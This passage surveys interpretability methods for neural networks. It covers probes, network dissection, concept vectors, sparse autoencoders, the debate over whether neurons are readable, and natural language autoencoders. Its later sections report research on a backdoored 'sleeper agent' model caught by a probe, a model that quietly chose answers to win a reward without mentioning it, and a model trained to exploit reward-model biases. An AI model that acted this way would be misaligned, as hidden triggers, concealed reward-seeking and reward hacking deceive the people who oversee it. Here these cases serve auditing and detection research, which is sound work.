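Explaining an output through a network's hidden units requires knowing what those units represent. Gilpin and colleagues divide the work of finding this out by whether researchers examine a whole layer, a single neuron, or a direction, which is a weighted combination of neurons. At all three levels, most methods compare activations with labels or examples that people supply, so they find only the information that someone thought to look for.

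### Layers: transfer and probes

One way to find out what a layer represents is to use it for a different task. *CNN Features off-the-shelf* (2014) took OverFeat, a network trained to classify objects in photographs, and fed its activations to simple classifiers for other image problems. According to Gilpin and colleagues, these included telling bird species apart and recognising scenes. The simple classifiers performed competitively with highly tuned specialist systems, so the activations must already have separated many of the categories those tasks needed. This reuse, called transfer learning, is very useful in practice because a new task no longer needs a whole new network.

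A probe applies the same idea as a measurement. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced the linear version. The researcher runs labelled examples through a trained network, records one layer's activations h for each, and trains a small classifier to predict the label y from h:

p = softmax(Wh + b), with loss L(W, b) = −(1/N) Σ log p(yᵢ | hᵢ).

Softmax turns the probe's raw scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The loss is the average −log probability given to the correct label, so it is 0 for a probe that always gives the correct label a probability of 1, and about 0.69 for one that always gives each of two labels a probability of one half. Training changes only W and b, not the network. Researchers then report the probe's accuracy on examples it was not trained on.

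In network A from the first section, the second hidden unit is 1 exactly when both sensors are on, so a probe can detect this without error by checking whether the unit is above 0.5. In network B, the hidden values are the same for (1,0) and (1,1), so no probe, however complicated, can tell whether both sensors are on. For these two inputs, the best probe gives each label a probability of one half, with a loss of 0.69. The table shows how many of the four inputs the best linear probe classifies correctly.

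| Property | From the sensors themselves | From A's hidden layer | From B's hidden layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one sensor is on | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Both sensors are on | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| The first sensor is on | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Exactly one sensor is on | 3 | 4 | 3 |

A probe's accuracy needs a baseline. A probe that is right in three out of four cases for "both sensors are on" does no better than one that always answers "no".

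In the last row, the sensors contain the answer, but no linear formula can extract it from them. In A's hidden layer, the answer is the first unit minus twice the second. A layer never holds more information about the input than the input does, but it can make some of that information easier to read. This is how to understand the 2016 paper's finding that classes become steadily easier to separate with a linear probe in deeper layers.

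### Neurons: network dissection

Probes use all of a layer's neurons together. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) instead treated each neuron as a detector and looked for the visual concept it detected best. The networks were convolutional, so each neuron applied the same filter at every position in an image and produced a map of activations. The test images were labelled for 1,197 concepts, including objects, parts of objects, materials, textures and colours, and most labels marked the exact pixels where the concept appeared.

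For each unit, they found the activation level that it exceeded at only 0.5% of positions across all the images. They enlarged its map to the size of the image and marked the region above that level. They then compared this region, M, with the region L that people had labelled with a concept:

IoU = (pixels in both M and L) / (pixels in M or L or both),

adding up the pixels over all the relevant images before dividing. IoU stands for "intersection over union". It is 1 if the regions coincide and 0 if they never overlap. A unit counted as a detector if its best score was above 0.04, and it took the name of the concept with that score. This is a lenient threshold. Two regions of equal size reach it when they share about 8% of their pixels.

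The score can understate how good a detector is, however, because a unit's marked region is always too small to cover a large object. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) describes a unit that scored only 0.09 for airplanes. On separate photographs, a simple threshold on the same unit distinguished airplanes from other objects with 85.6% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

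That unit belongs to VGG-16, an image classifier trained to recognise 365 kinds of scene, such as airfields and ski resorts. In its last convolutional layer, which has 512 units, the researchers found detectors for 51 classes of object, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. For this later study, they used the top 1% of activations and had a computer vision model label the images. The network had developed object detectors even though its training data had labels only for scenes.

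People mostly agreed with the names, at least in deeper layers. In the 2017 study, raters saw the image patches that most activated each unit of AlexNet, an older classifier, and judged whether the automatic name described them. Among units that people could interpret, raters accepted 71% of the names in the last convolutional layer but only 37% in the first. For descriptions written by other people, the rates were 91% in the last layer and 82% in the first. Some errors occur because the concept a unit detects is missing from the list, so the unit gets a poor score or a wrong name. The method also assigns only one name per unit, although some units respond to several things.

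A later layer can use any combination of neurons, so it is not obvious that single neurons should be labelled with concepts. Bau's group tested this by applying a random rotation to the 256 units of AlexNet's last convolutional layer, which replaced each unit with a mixture of all of them. A rotation loses no information because it can be undone exactly, but the number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%. Single neurons evidently match human concepts much better than random directions do. Zhou, Bau and colleagues retrained the layers above in a longer version of the study, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017). Accuracy reached 51.9% with the original units and 51.7% with the rotated ones, so the network performed about equally well with far fewer concept detectors.

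### Directions: concept activation vectors

If a concept is spread over many neurons, no single neuron will score well for it, but a direction may still represent it. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) find such directions from examples. To study stripes, a user collects pictures of striped things and random pictures, records the activations both sets produce in one layer, and trains a linear classifier to tell the two groups of activations apart. Thirty pictures were sometimes enough for this. The concept activation vector, v, is the direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, pointing towards the striped examples.

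Up to this point the method is a probe. The next step measures whether the output is sensitive to the direction. Let F(h) be the network's score for "zebra" as a function of the layer's activations h. The sensitivity for one picture is the directional derivative, the rate at which the score changes as the activations move along v:

S = lim (F(h + εv) − F(h))/ε as ε → 0, which equals ∇F(h) · v.

The TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors) score is the fraction of zebra pictures for which S is positive. It ignores the size of S, so a concept that raises every picture's zebra score only very slightly gets the maximum TCAV score of 1.

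Any set of pictures, even a random one, yields a vector. Kim's group therefore repeats the procedure, typically 500 times, with different random pictures, and keeps a concept only if its scores differ significantly from 0.5. This test eliminated "dotted", which had seemed important for zebras in one layer of an image classifier. Red for fire engines survived, as did "female" for aprons, an undesirable association. The group also checked the method on networks trained on photographs with captions written into them, and applied it to a model that grades diabetic eye disease. For the mild grade, that model was sensitive to a kind of aneurysm that doctors associate with the moderate grade, and it did often mistake mild cases for moderate ones.

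Network A shows a weakness that may remain even after repetition with new random pictures. Its output is the first hidden unit minus the second, so the gradient with respect to the hidden layer is always (1, −1). At least three directions perfectly separate "both sensors on" from the other inputs.

| Direction in A's hidden layer | Separates "both on"? | Sensitivity of the output |
|---|---|---|
| First unit only: (1, 0) | Yes, at 1.5 | +1 |
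| Both units equally: (1, 1)/√2 | Yes, at √2 | 0 |
| Second unit only: (0, 1) | Yes, at 0.5 | −1 |

A user could conclude that the concept raises the output, lowers it or has no effect, depending on which direction the classifier finds. The middle row is the most sensible result, because switching on the second sensor when the first is already on moves the activations along (1, 1) and leaves the output at 1. A classifier that places its boundary as far as possible from both groups would find this direction, but other classifiers might not.

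The three levels overlap. A single neuron is a direction in which every other neuron has weight zero, and a linear probe for a yes-or-no property also defines a direction. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) treats neurons, directions, probes and the features of sparse autoencoders alike, as units that produce a single number for each input.

### Information that is present but unused

Give network A a third hidden unit that copies the first sensor, and set its outgoing weight to zero:

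output = ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) + 0 × ReLU(x1).

A probe on the hidden layer now reads the first sensor perfectly, which was impossible before. But deleting the third unit doesn't change the output. A probe on B also reads the first sensor perfectly, because B's first hidden unit copies it. Deleting that unit changes B's output from 1 to 0 whenever the first sensor is on. The two probes give identical results even though B uses its copy and A doesn't.

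*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) points out that neuroscientists have met the same problem. Researchers can use broad parts of the human visual system to decode the category of an object someone is looking at, but only some of those representations predict how the person will categorise it.

Deleting units is the most direct test of whether a network uses them. Bau's 2020 study removed units from VGG-16's last convolutional layer. For the task of distinguishing ski resorts from other scenes, the four units whose individual removal reduced accuracy most detected snow, mountains, houses and trees. Removing all four reduced accuracy from 81.4% to 64.0%, and removing the 20 most important units reduced it to 53.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Keeping only those 20 and removing the other 492 left accuracy at 77.7%. Across all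 365 scenes, removing the 20 most important units for each scene reduced accuracy to 53.0% on average.

This is strong evidence that the network relies on a few units for each scene, but weaker evidence that a unit's name indicates its importance, because the researchers selected units by how much damage removing them caused and looked up the names afterwards. They did find that units with clearer names tended to matter for more scenes. By contrast, *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) found that in networks trained on CIFAR-10, a small image dataset, units that responded selectively to one class tended to be less important to the output, with a correlation of −0.43. Most of that effect came from early layers, and in later layers selectivity and importance were unrelated. The two studies measured different kinds of selectivity, since a snow detector is selective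 for one concept but useful for many classes. Both suggest that inferring a unit's importance from how selective it looks is unsafe.

### Control tasks

High probe accuracy can mislead even about what information the activations contain, because the probe may have learned the task itself. Given enough examples, a flexible probe that can identify each word from its activations can memorise a label for it. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much probes memorise. In their main task, probes used activations from the language model ELMo to predict each word's part of speech from a set of 45 tags. For the control task, they gave each word a random tag and kept that tag wherever the word appeared, so a probe could learn the tags only by memorising them word by word. They call a probe's accuracy on the main task minus its accuracy on the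 control task its selectivity.

| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Part of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes are about equally accurate on the real task, but the 1,000-unit probe learned meaningless tags almost as well as real ones, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about how ELMo represents grammar. The control can also change how layers compare. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes may do better on the first layer only because it makes the word easier to identify.

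The design of the control is disputed. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agrees that probes need baselines but objects that random tags do not resemble language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence, but in the control task it always has the same tag, so the ideal control probe only memorises. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020), which reuses Hewitt and Liang's data and code, replaces accuracy with a measure that also includes the effort needed to reach it. A property counts as more strongly encoded if a simpler probe can extract it. Both alternatives refine the question of what a layer encodes, but neither shows whether the network uses that information.

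### Probing for properties a task does not need

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested whether networks hold information they have no use for. They trained networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, using sentence pairs in which a property such as tense never varied and so could not help with the answer. For tense, they started with about 393,000 training pairs and kept the roughly 70,000 in which the main verbs of both sentences were in the past tense. They made similar sets with only singular subjects and only singular objects. For comparison, they trained the same kinds of network on equally large samples of ordinary pairs. They then probed all the networks with sentences in which the property did vary.

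These results are for one of the four kinds of network. It reads a sentence in both directions and averages the activations for the sentence's words. Guessing would give 50%.

| Property probed | Trained on ordinary pairs | Trained on pairs where the property never varied |
|---|---|---|
| Tense of the main verb | 82.9% | 82.8% |
| Number of the subject | 79.5% | 78.8% |
| Number of the object | 76.1% | 75.5% |

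The probes did almost equally well whether or not the property could have helped. Much of the information came from the networks' initial word vectors, which had already been trained on other text. When Ravichander's group started the same kind of network from random word vectors and trained it on all the pairs, probe accuracy for tense fell from 82.5% to 61.4%. That is still above chance, and again it made almost no difference whether tense had varied in training.

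They also built an artificial task in which a network had to decide whether two strings of letters began with the same letter. They inserted the letter c at random into half of the strings, where it was irrelevant to the answer. Probes could still detect the c well above chance, though less well in smaller networks. This makes sense because training rewards correct answers and does little to make a network with spare capacity discard other information. The networks are much simpler than current language models, but they are enough to show that a network can be trained successfully and still carry information its task never required.

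### Amnesic probing

Ravichander's experiments require training new networks. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, test an existing one by removing a property from its activations and measuring what happens to its output. They first train a linear probe for the property. If w is the probe's direction, they subtract the part of the activations that lies along it:

h̃ = h − (h · w / ‖w‖²) w.

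After the probe's direction is subtracted from the representation, that probe can no longer detect the property, but another probe may find it along a different direction. The researchers therefore train a new probe and repeat the subtraction until no linear probe beats always guessing the most common label by more than one percentage point. Removing a property with many labels means removing many directions, which could damage the network regardless of what those directions represent. As a control, the researchers remove the same number of random directions.

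They applied this to the final layer of BERT, a language model that predicts words from their context and represents each word with 768 numbers. In the first experiment, the input included the word to be predicted, and BERT predicted it correctly about 94% of the time before any removal.

| Property | Probe accuracy (commonest label) | Directions removed | Word prediction after removal | After removing random directions |
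|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation to another word | 76.0% (11.4%) | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 types | 89.5% (13.2%) | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 types | 92.3% (31.8%) | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% (86.1%) | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% (59.3%) | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% (58.5%) | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

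The rows for part of speech and phrase boundaries are the most informative. Probes detected both well, but removing part of speech did far more harm than removing random directions, while removing phrase boundaries did none and even helped slightly. Elazar's group found no correlation between probe accuracy and importance to the output. Six properties are weak evidence of a general trend, but the phrase boundary results alone show that a probe can succeed on information that the output doesn't depend on at that point, though BERT may have used it in earlier layers.

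The large drop in the first row is much weaker evidence than its size suggests. Elazar and colleagues conclude that grammatical relations are important for word prediction, but removing 738 of 768 directions leaves almost nothing, and removing as many random directions was nearly as destructive. When they hid the word to be predicted, as in BERT's training, accuracy was 4.7% after either removal. By their own rule, this result is no evidence that BERT uses grammatical relations.

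A removal can also take away more than intended. In the three-unit version of A, removing every linear trace of the first sensor would also alter the count of active sensors, so the output would change even though the copying unit does nothing. Elazar's group check for such side effects by giving the removed property back to the model as an extra input and retraining the final step. This restored accuracy to 92.7% for the 45 parts of speech, but only to 73.8% for grammatical relations.

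Barez and colleagues note that a network may still use a piece of information even if removing it from one place doesn't change the output, because the network may hold a second copy elsewhere or compute the same output in another way.

### Probes in 2025 and 2026

Probes remain among the most widely used tools for studying language models, partly because they require little computation. *LPASS* (2025) applies them to compressed language models used to find security flaws in code. The paper also lists other recent uses, including the study of hallucinations, document ranking and attempts to reduce sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

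In their survey, Barez and colleagues accept probes as evidence that information is present, as a way to compare layers, and as a source of hypotheses. They do not accept probes as evidence that a model uses the information, which requires an intervention, and they warn against judging a model's safety from probe results. A failed probe does not show that a property is absent, since the network may encode it in a form the probe cannot read. They recommend that researchers report a control task, use the simplest probe that works, and check that results hold across random starting points and data splits.

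One such intervention is activation patching. The researcher runs the model on an input that has the property, records the part of the activations that lies along the probe's direction, and substitutes it into a run on an input without the property. If the output shifts accordingly, the model uses what the probe found. Another is steering, which adds a multiple of the direction to the activations, h̃ = h + αv. Adding any amount to the idle third unit of A would leave its output unchanged, while adding to the first unit of B would raise B's output. In language models, steering along a single direction has strongly changed how often a model refuses requests. Barez and colleagues caution that a direction found on one set of inputs may not work on others, and that successful steering may affect several things at once. Successful steering shows that the direction influences the behaviour but doesn't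 explain how the model normally produces it.

Some uses do not need this further step. In a 2024 experiment described by Barez and colleagues, MacDiarmid and colleagues studied a "sleeper agent", a language model trained to behave normally until a trigger, such as a particular year, appears in its input. They averaged the difference in activations between pairs of prompts in which an assistant answered "yes" or "no" to questions such as whether it was doing something dangerous. None of these prompts needed to contain the trigger or the harmful behaviour. The resulting direction separated triggered from normal inputs with an AUROC above 99%, meaning that a randomly chosen triggered input scored higher than a randomly chosen normal one more than 99% of the time.

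An alarm only has to detect the state, so it doesn't matter whether the model uses that direction. MacDiarmid's group think the detector worked because triggered and normal inputs produced activations so different that many directions would have separated them. A model that acquired a hidden behaviour in some other way might not show such a clear difference, so the result may not extend to it.

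## Sparse features and written descriptions of activations

A probe finds only the property that a researcher trained it to find. Two newer methods don't require researchers to choose properties in advance. A sparse autoencoder breaks activations down into a large set of learned features, and a natural language autoencoder turns activations into English sentences. Researchers began using sparse autoencoders because many neurons in large networks seemed to have no single meaning.

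### Neurons with several meanings

Some neurons, called polysemantic, respond to several unrelated concepts. The best-known example is a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image classifier, that responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Network dissection, which labels each neuron with its best-matching concept, might call this one a cat detector, which would be wrong when the neuron responds to a car. Polysemantic neurons also make outputs harder to explain, because knowing that this neuron contributed to an output doesn't show whether the network was responding to a cat or a car.

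According to the superposition hypothesis, polysemantic neurons result from limited space. Elhage and colleagues (2022) argued in *Toy Models of Superposition* that a network can represent more features than it has neurons if each feature has its own direction and the directions overlap. A space of n dimensions has at most n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n. Overlapping features interfere with each other, but this does little harm as long as few of them are active at once.

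Suppose a layer has two units, whose values may be negative, and has to represent three features: whether a text is French, whether it is a contract and whether it is a recipe. It can give the features directions 120 degrees apart, at (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). A later layer reads a feature by taking the dot product of the activations with that feature's direction and applying a ReLU.

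| Features present | Activations | Reading for French, contract, recipe |
|---|---|---|
| French | (1, 0) | 1, 0, 0 |
| Contract | (−0.5, 0.87) | 0, 1, 0 |
| Recipe | (−0.5, −0.87) | 0, 0, 1 |
| French and contract | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 |

A feature that occurs alone is read out at full strength, two that occur together are read out at half strength, and all three together cancel out. Neither unit represents a single feature. The first, for example, has the value 1 for French and −0.5 for either contracts or recipes. Rotating all three directions by the same angle would work equally well, so the mixture in each unit is arbitrary. If real networks are like this, studying their neurons one at a time is largely a waste of effort, and researchers need a way to recover the directions.

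### How a sparse autoencoder works

An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its input after passing it through an intermediate code. In a sparse autoencoder, the code usually has many more entries than the activation vector, but only a few of them are above zero for any one input. For an activation vector h:

- The encoder computes f = ReLU(Eh + b).
- The decoder computes ĥ = Df + c.
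- The loss is ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ fᵢ.

Each entry of f is the strength of one feature, and the matching column of D is a unit vector giving that feature's direction. The first term of the loss penalises inaccurate reconstruction. The second penalises active features in proportion to their strength, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. Training adjusts E, D, b and c on activations from many inputs, while the network under study stays fixed.

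Network A's hidden layer is a convenient example because it takes only three values: (0, 0) with no sensor on, (1, 0) with one on and (2, 1) with both on. The example autoencoder has b and c set to zero, feature directions (1, 0) and (0.89, 0.45), and the encoder f₁ = ReLU(h₁ − 2h₂), f₂ = ReLU(2.24h₂). The last two columns use λ = 0.1.

| Sensors on | h | f₁ | f₂ | ĥ | Loss | Loss with A's own units as features |
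|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| One | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | (1, 0) | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Both | (2, 1) | 0 | 2.24 | (2, 1) | 0.22 | 0.30 |

The features are easy to name because f₁ means "exactly one sensor is on" and f₂ means "both are on". They reproduce the activations perfectly, as A's own units trivially do, but with a lower loss than those units. However, A works by counting the active sensors and subtracting one if both are on. Someone who saw only the learned features would conclude that A has a separate detector for each case, and would miss the subtraction. Autoencoders for real networks have far more features than the layer has neurons, but they are trained with the same penalty.

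Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that nothing in the loss rewards features that people can understand. A person or another model has to name each feature afterwards by looking at the inputs that activate it most. Researchers then check how well the name predicts the feature's activity on other text. This check can't distinguish a correct name from a name for something that tends to occur alongside what the feature represents, so a name that predicts well may fail on different data.

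### Findings in large models

*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken et al., 2023) applied the method to a small language model with a single layer of 512 neurons and extracted more than 4,000 features, including ones for DNA sequences, legal text and Hebrew script. A human rater scored neurons and features out of 14 for how well a single hypothesis explained them. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis, and the median feature scored 12.

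A year later, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained autoencoders with up to 34 million features on Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet. One feature was active for mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and for photographs of it. When the researchers fixed this feature at ten times its normal maximum, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. The intervention shows that the feature's direction affects the output, which naming the feature from examples could not show. About two thirds of the largest autoencoder's features were never active in a sample of ten million tokens.

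### Criticisms of sparse autoencoders and replies to them

Autoencoders reconstruct activations less accurately than it seems. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that when an autoencoder's output replaces the original activations at one layer of a language model, the model usually predicts text only as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even less than a hundredth, of the computing power. Studying several layers together could make the loss worse. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, replied that this seemed true, although the damage is hard to convert into computing power. He thought that nobody yet knew how to measure an autoencoder's quality and guessed that the method could be useful anyway.

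The features also depend on the training run. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders with about 131,000 features on one layer of Llama 3 8B and changed only the random starting weights. The runs shared only about 30% of their features. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the method finds a fixed list of features the network uses.

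Leask and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They trained a second autoencoder on the feature directions of the first and found that many of the original features could be split into several others. For example, a feature for Einstein split into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". Larger autoencoders also had features for information that smaller ones had missed, so no single size gives a complete list of basic parts. Features that combine several concepts are unsurprising given the penalty. In the example from network A, one feature for "both sensors are on" had a lower loss than two units that together represented the same state, and a common combination of concepts in a language model can get its own feature for the same reason.

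AxBench, a 2025 benchmark by Wu and colleagues, compared sparse autoencoders with simpler tools on two Gemma 2 models. Sparse autoencoders were not competitive at detecting a concept in text or at making a model write about one. Subtracting the average activation without the concept from the average activation with it worked better for detection, and asking for the concept in the prompt worked better for making a model write about it. Sparse autoencoders can also yield plausible-looking explanations of untrained networks with random weights, according to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025).

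Defenders of sparse autoencoders have responded to the benchmark result. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering – If You Select the Right Features*, found that the features most active on a concept are often not the ones that affect the output. Choosing features by their effect on the output made steering two to three times as effective, and competitive with methods trained on labelled examples. Peng and colleagues (2025) argue that AxBench tests the wrong use, because researchers who already know which concept they want can collect examples and train a detector, whereas a sparse autoencoder can reveal concepts that nobody thought to look for. Leask's group also suggest choosing an autoencoder's size to suit the task. Anthropic's interpretability team still uses the method, and the company's *Circuits Updates* (June 2026) describes it as a valuable tool.

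These replies make a reasonable case for using sparse autoencoders to generate hypotheses, but they don't support the stronger claim that the features are the network's own basic parts.

### The case for returning to neurons

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had abandoned neurons by mistake. He calls the essay an informal "working hypothesis", but it carries some weight because he helped find the original evidence for superposition in InceptionV1. He and Chris Olah had described a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons, supposedly so that later neurons could recover it. Cammarata now writes that no later neuron reads that combination, and that he knows of no other published circuit of the right kind.

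The essay attributes the confusing neurons in InceptionV1's late layers to flaws in the architecture and to weak tools. Cammarata retrained the network with ordinary architectural improvements, keeping its size and training data the same, and 99–100% of the last layer's neurons became easy to interpret. Across a 300-fold range of sizes, neurons in smaller versions responded to broader categories, such as many kinds of car, instead of arbitrary mixtures. The neuron for cats and cars apparently responds to a V shape that both have.

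Cammarata calls the main alternative to superposition "recursive generalization", in which a neuron begins with one pattern and gradually adds related ones. In one case, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think its inputs were unrelated.

For the language model Qwen3-32B, the essay gives preliminary estimates for neuron poles. (A pole is the positive or negative side of a neuron's range, since the two can have different roles.)

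| Share of neuron poles | Assessment |
|---|---|
| About 90% | One main job, often with small related offshoots |
| About 7% | Two related jobs |
| About 2–4% | Not yet understood |

By comparison, a 2023 project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Better tools, newer models and a more generous definition of "one job" may each explain part of this large difference. Cammarata acknowledges that the figures depend on how one counts weak activations and closely related meanings. For example, a neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Whether it counts as polysemantic depends on whether the reader sees these as different topics or as offshoots of the same one.

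*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper from Goodfire, provides more testable evidence. It studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its blocks of neurons. Removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations for each token raised the model's loss, its average prediction error, by only 2.9%. AI agents then wrote short descriptions of individual neurons. Given a description, another model could distinguish passages on which the neuron fired from random ones with 95% accuracy. Replacing a neuron's strong activations with ones simulated from its description reversed 73% of the recoverable damage from deleting the neuron. The simulation is the more demanding test, because almost any description of the right topic will distinguish relevant passages from random ones. Tigges and colleagues concede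 that some neurons really are polysemantic.

Shone and Dunlap, two researchers at Anthropic, obtained related results by looking at what neurons contribute to the output. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026) describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct whose inputs look unrelated but whose contribution is the same: it adds "John" both when the prompt is about the password cracker John the Ripper and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. *Part 2* (2026) reports that single neurons steer models about as well as trained methods, but usually detect harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

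### Responses to the essay

*Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's coverage, reports that several researchers were unconvinced. Chris Potts of Stanford calls the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the workings of leading models and objects that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Nanda finds the work interesting but does not think it significantly changes the overall picture. Cammarata agrees that some readers have taken the claims too far and that the importance of combinations of neurons is an open question.

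The most detailed response so far, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), extends Goodfire's test by measuring how many neurons each of 23 open models needs per token to keep the rise in loss within 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rises from about 14,000 to about 286,000. inneratom-ai also notes that Goodfire's count left out one block of neurons that is active for every token. Including it raises the share that Goodfire kept from 7.8% to about 18%. These measurements show that readable neurons would not make a model's answers easy to explain, because nobody can read hundreds of thousands of descriptions for every token. They don't test the claim that 90% of neuron poles have one main job, which inneratom-ai plans to examine next.

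The two sides of the dispute may partly be describing different parts of the model. A transformer carries information from layer to layer in a shared vector called the residual stream, and each layer's neurons read from that vector and add to it. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects something like superposition in the residual stream, where the need for compression is much greater, but not in the neurons, where interference would add too much noise. On this view, Cammarata could be right about neurons, but evidence that neurons are readable would not show that the residual stream is too, and researchers would still need sparse autoencoders to study it.

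### Natural language autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder can express an activation only as a combination of its learned features, and people still have to work out what those features mean. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) replaces the list of features with English text. The method uses two modified copies of the language model under study.

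1. The verbalizer receives a fixed prompt in which the activation vector h takes the place of one token, and generates a description of up to a few hundred words.
2. The reconstructor reads only the description and produces a vector ĥ.
3. Training rewards the pair for making ĥ close to h.

The loss is the average of ‖h − ĥ‖². The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, while the verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with −‖h − ĥ‖² as its reward. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the fraction of variance explained:

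FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²),

where h̄ is the mean activation. Always guessing the mean would score 0, and perfect reconstruction would score 1. Their autoencoders for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

Nothing in this objective requires readable text, and in some early runs the text became garbled even as reconstruction improved. The group therefore first trained both copies on summaries, written by Claude Opus 4.5, of the text leading up to each activation. This training alone gave a score of 0.3 to 0.4. The group also penalised the verbalizer for drifting far from its initial style.

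The descriptions have helped researchers generate hypotheses. For example, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian long before the answer began, which suggested that the model had taken the user for a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the answers.

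The group also tested descriptions by editing them. In one experiment, the user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt indicated that the model would be rewarded for even ones. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of one activation, reconstructed vectors from both versions, and added the difference to the model's activations. The model then chose odd numbers more often than when they added a random vector instead. The edit didn't mention odd numbers, so this result is better evidence than that of a similar experiment, in which changing "rabbit" to "mouse" in a description changed a poem's rhyme about half the time.

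In a larger test, AI agents investigated a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that its developers had trained to exploit supposed biases in reward models, the systems that score answers during training. Agents with a natural language autoencoder could discover this motive without seeing the training data. Agents with a sparse autoencoder found features for the model's individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not the idea that connected them. This weakens the argument that sparse autoencoders are best at finding the unexpected. But the comparison was somewhat uneven, because the verbalizer and reconstructor began as copies of the altered model and so already had its knowledge. The choice of layer also mattered, since an autoencoder trained on a later layer produced no mention of reward models.

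### Identifying an activation without describing it

The descriptions often contain false statements. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that statements about general themes are more reliable than statements about details, and that statements repeated at several neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true. They recommend reading descriptions for their themes and confirming any conclusion with another method.

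Šekrst and Geld argue that the problem lies in the training objective. Accurate reconstruction shows that a text contains enough information to identify an activation, but the text can still describe it falsely. Suppose a verbalizer describes Network A's hidden state (1, 0) as "the first sensor is on". The reconstructor can learn to turn that sentence, or an unrelated word like "Tuesday", into (1, 0), and the score is perfect either way. But the sentence is false whenever only the second sensor is on, and the hidden layer doesn't record which sensor is on.

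In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) looked for this failure in a published autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B, changing specific statements in the descriptions one at a time and measuring whether reconstruction got worse. Only about 2% of the changes made it worse, although the descriptions as a whole allowed good reconstruction, so the score evidently depended on the general subject. The true figure is probably higher than 2%, because in a control the test detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time.

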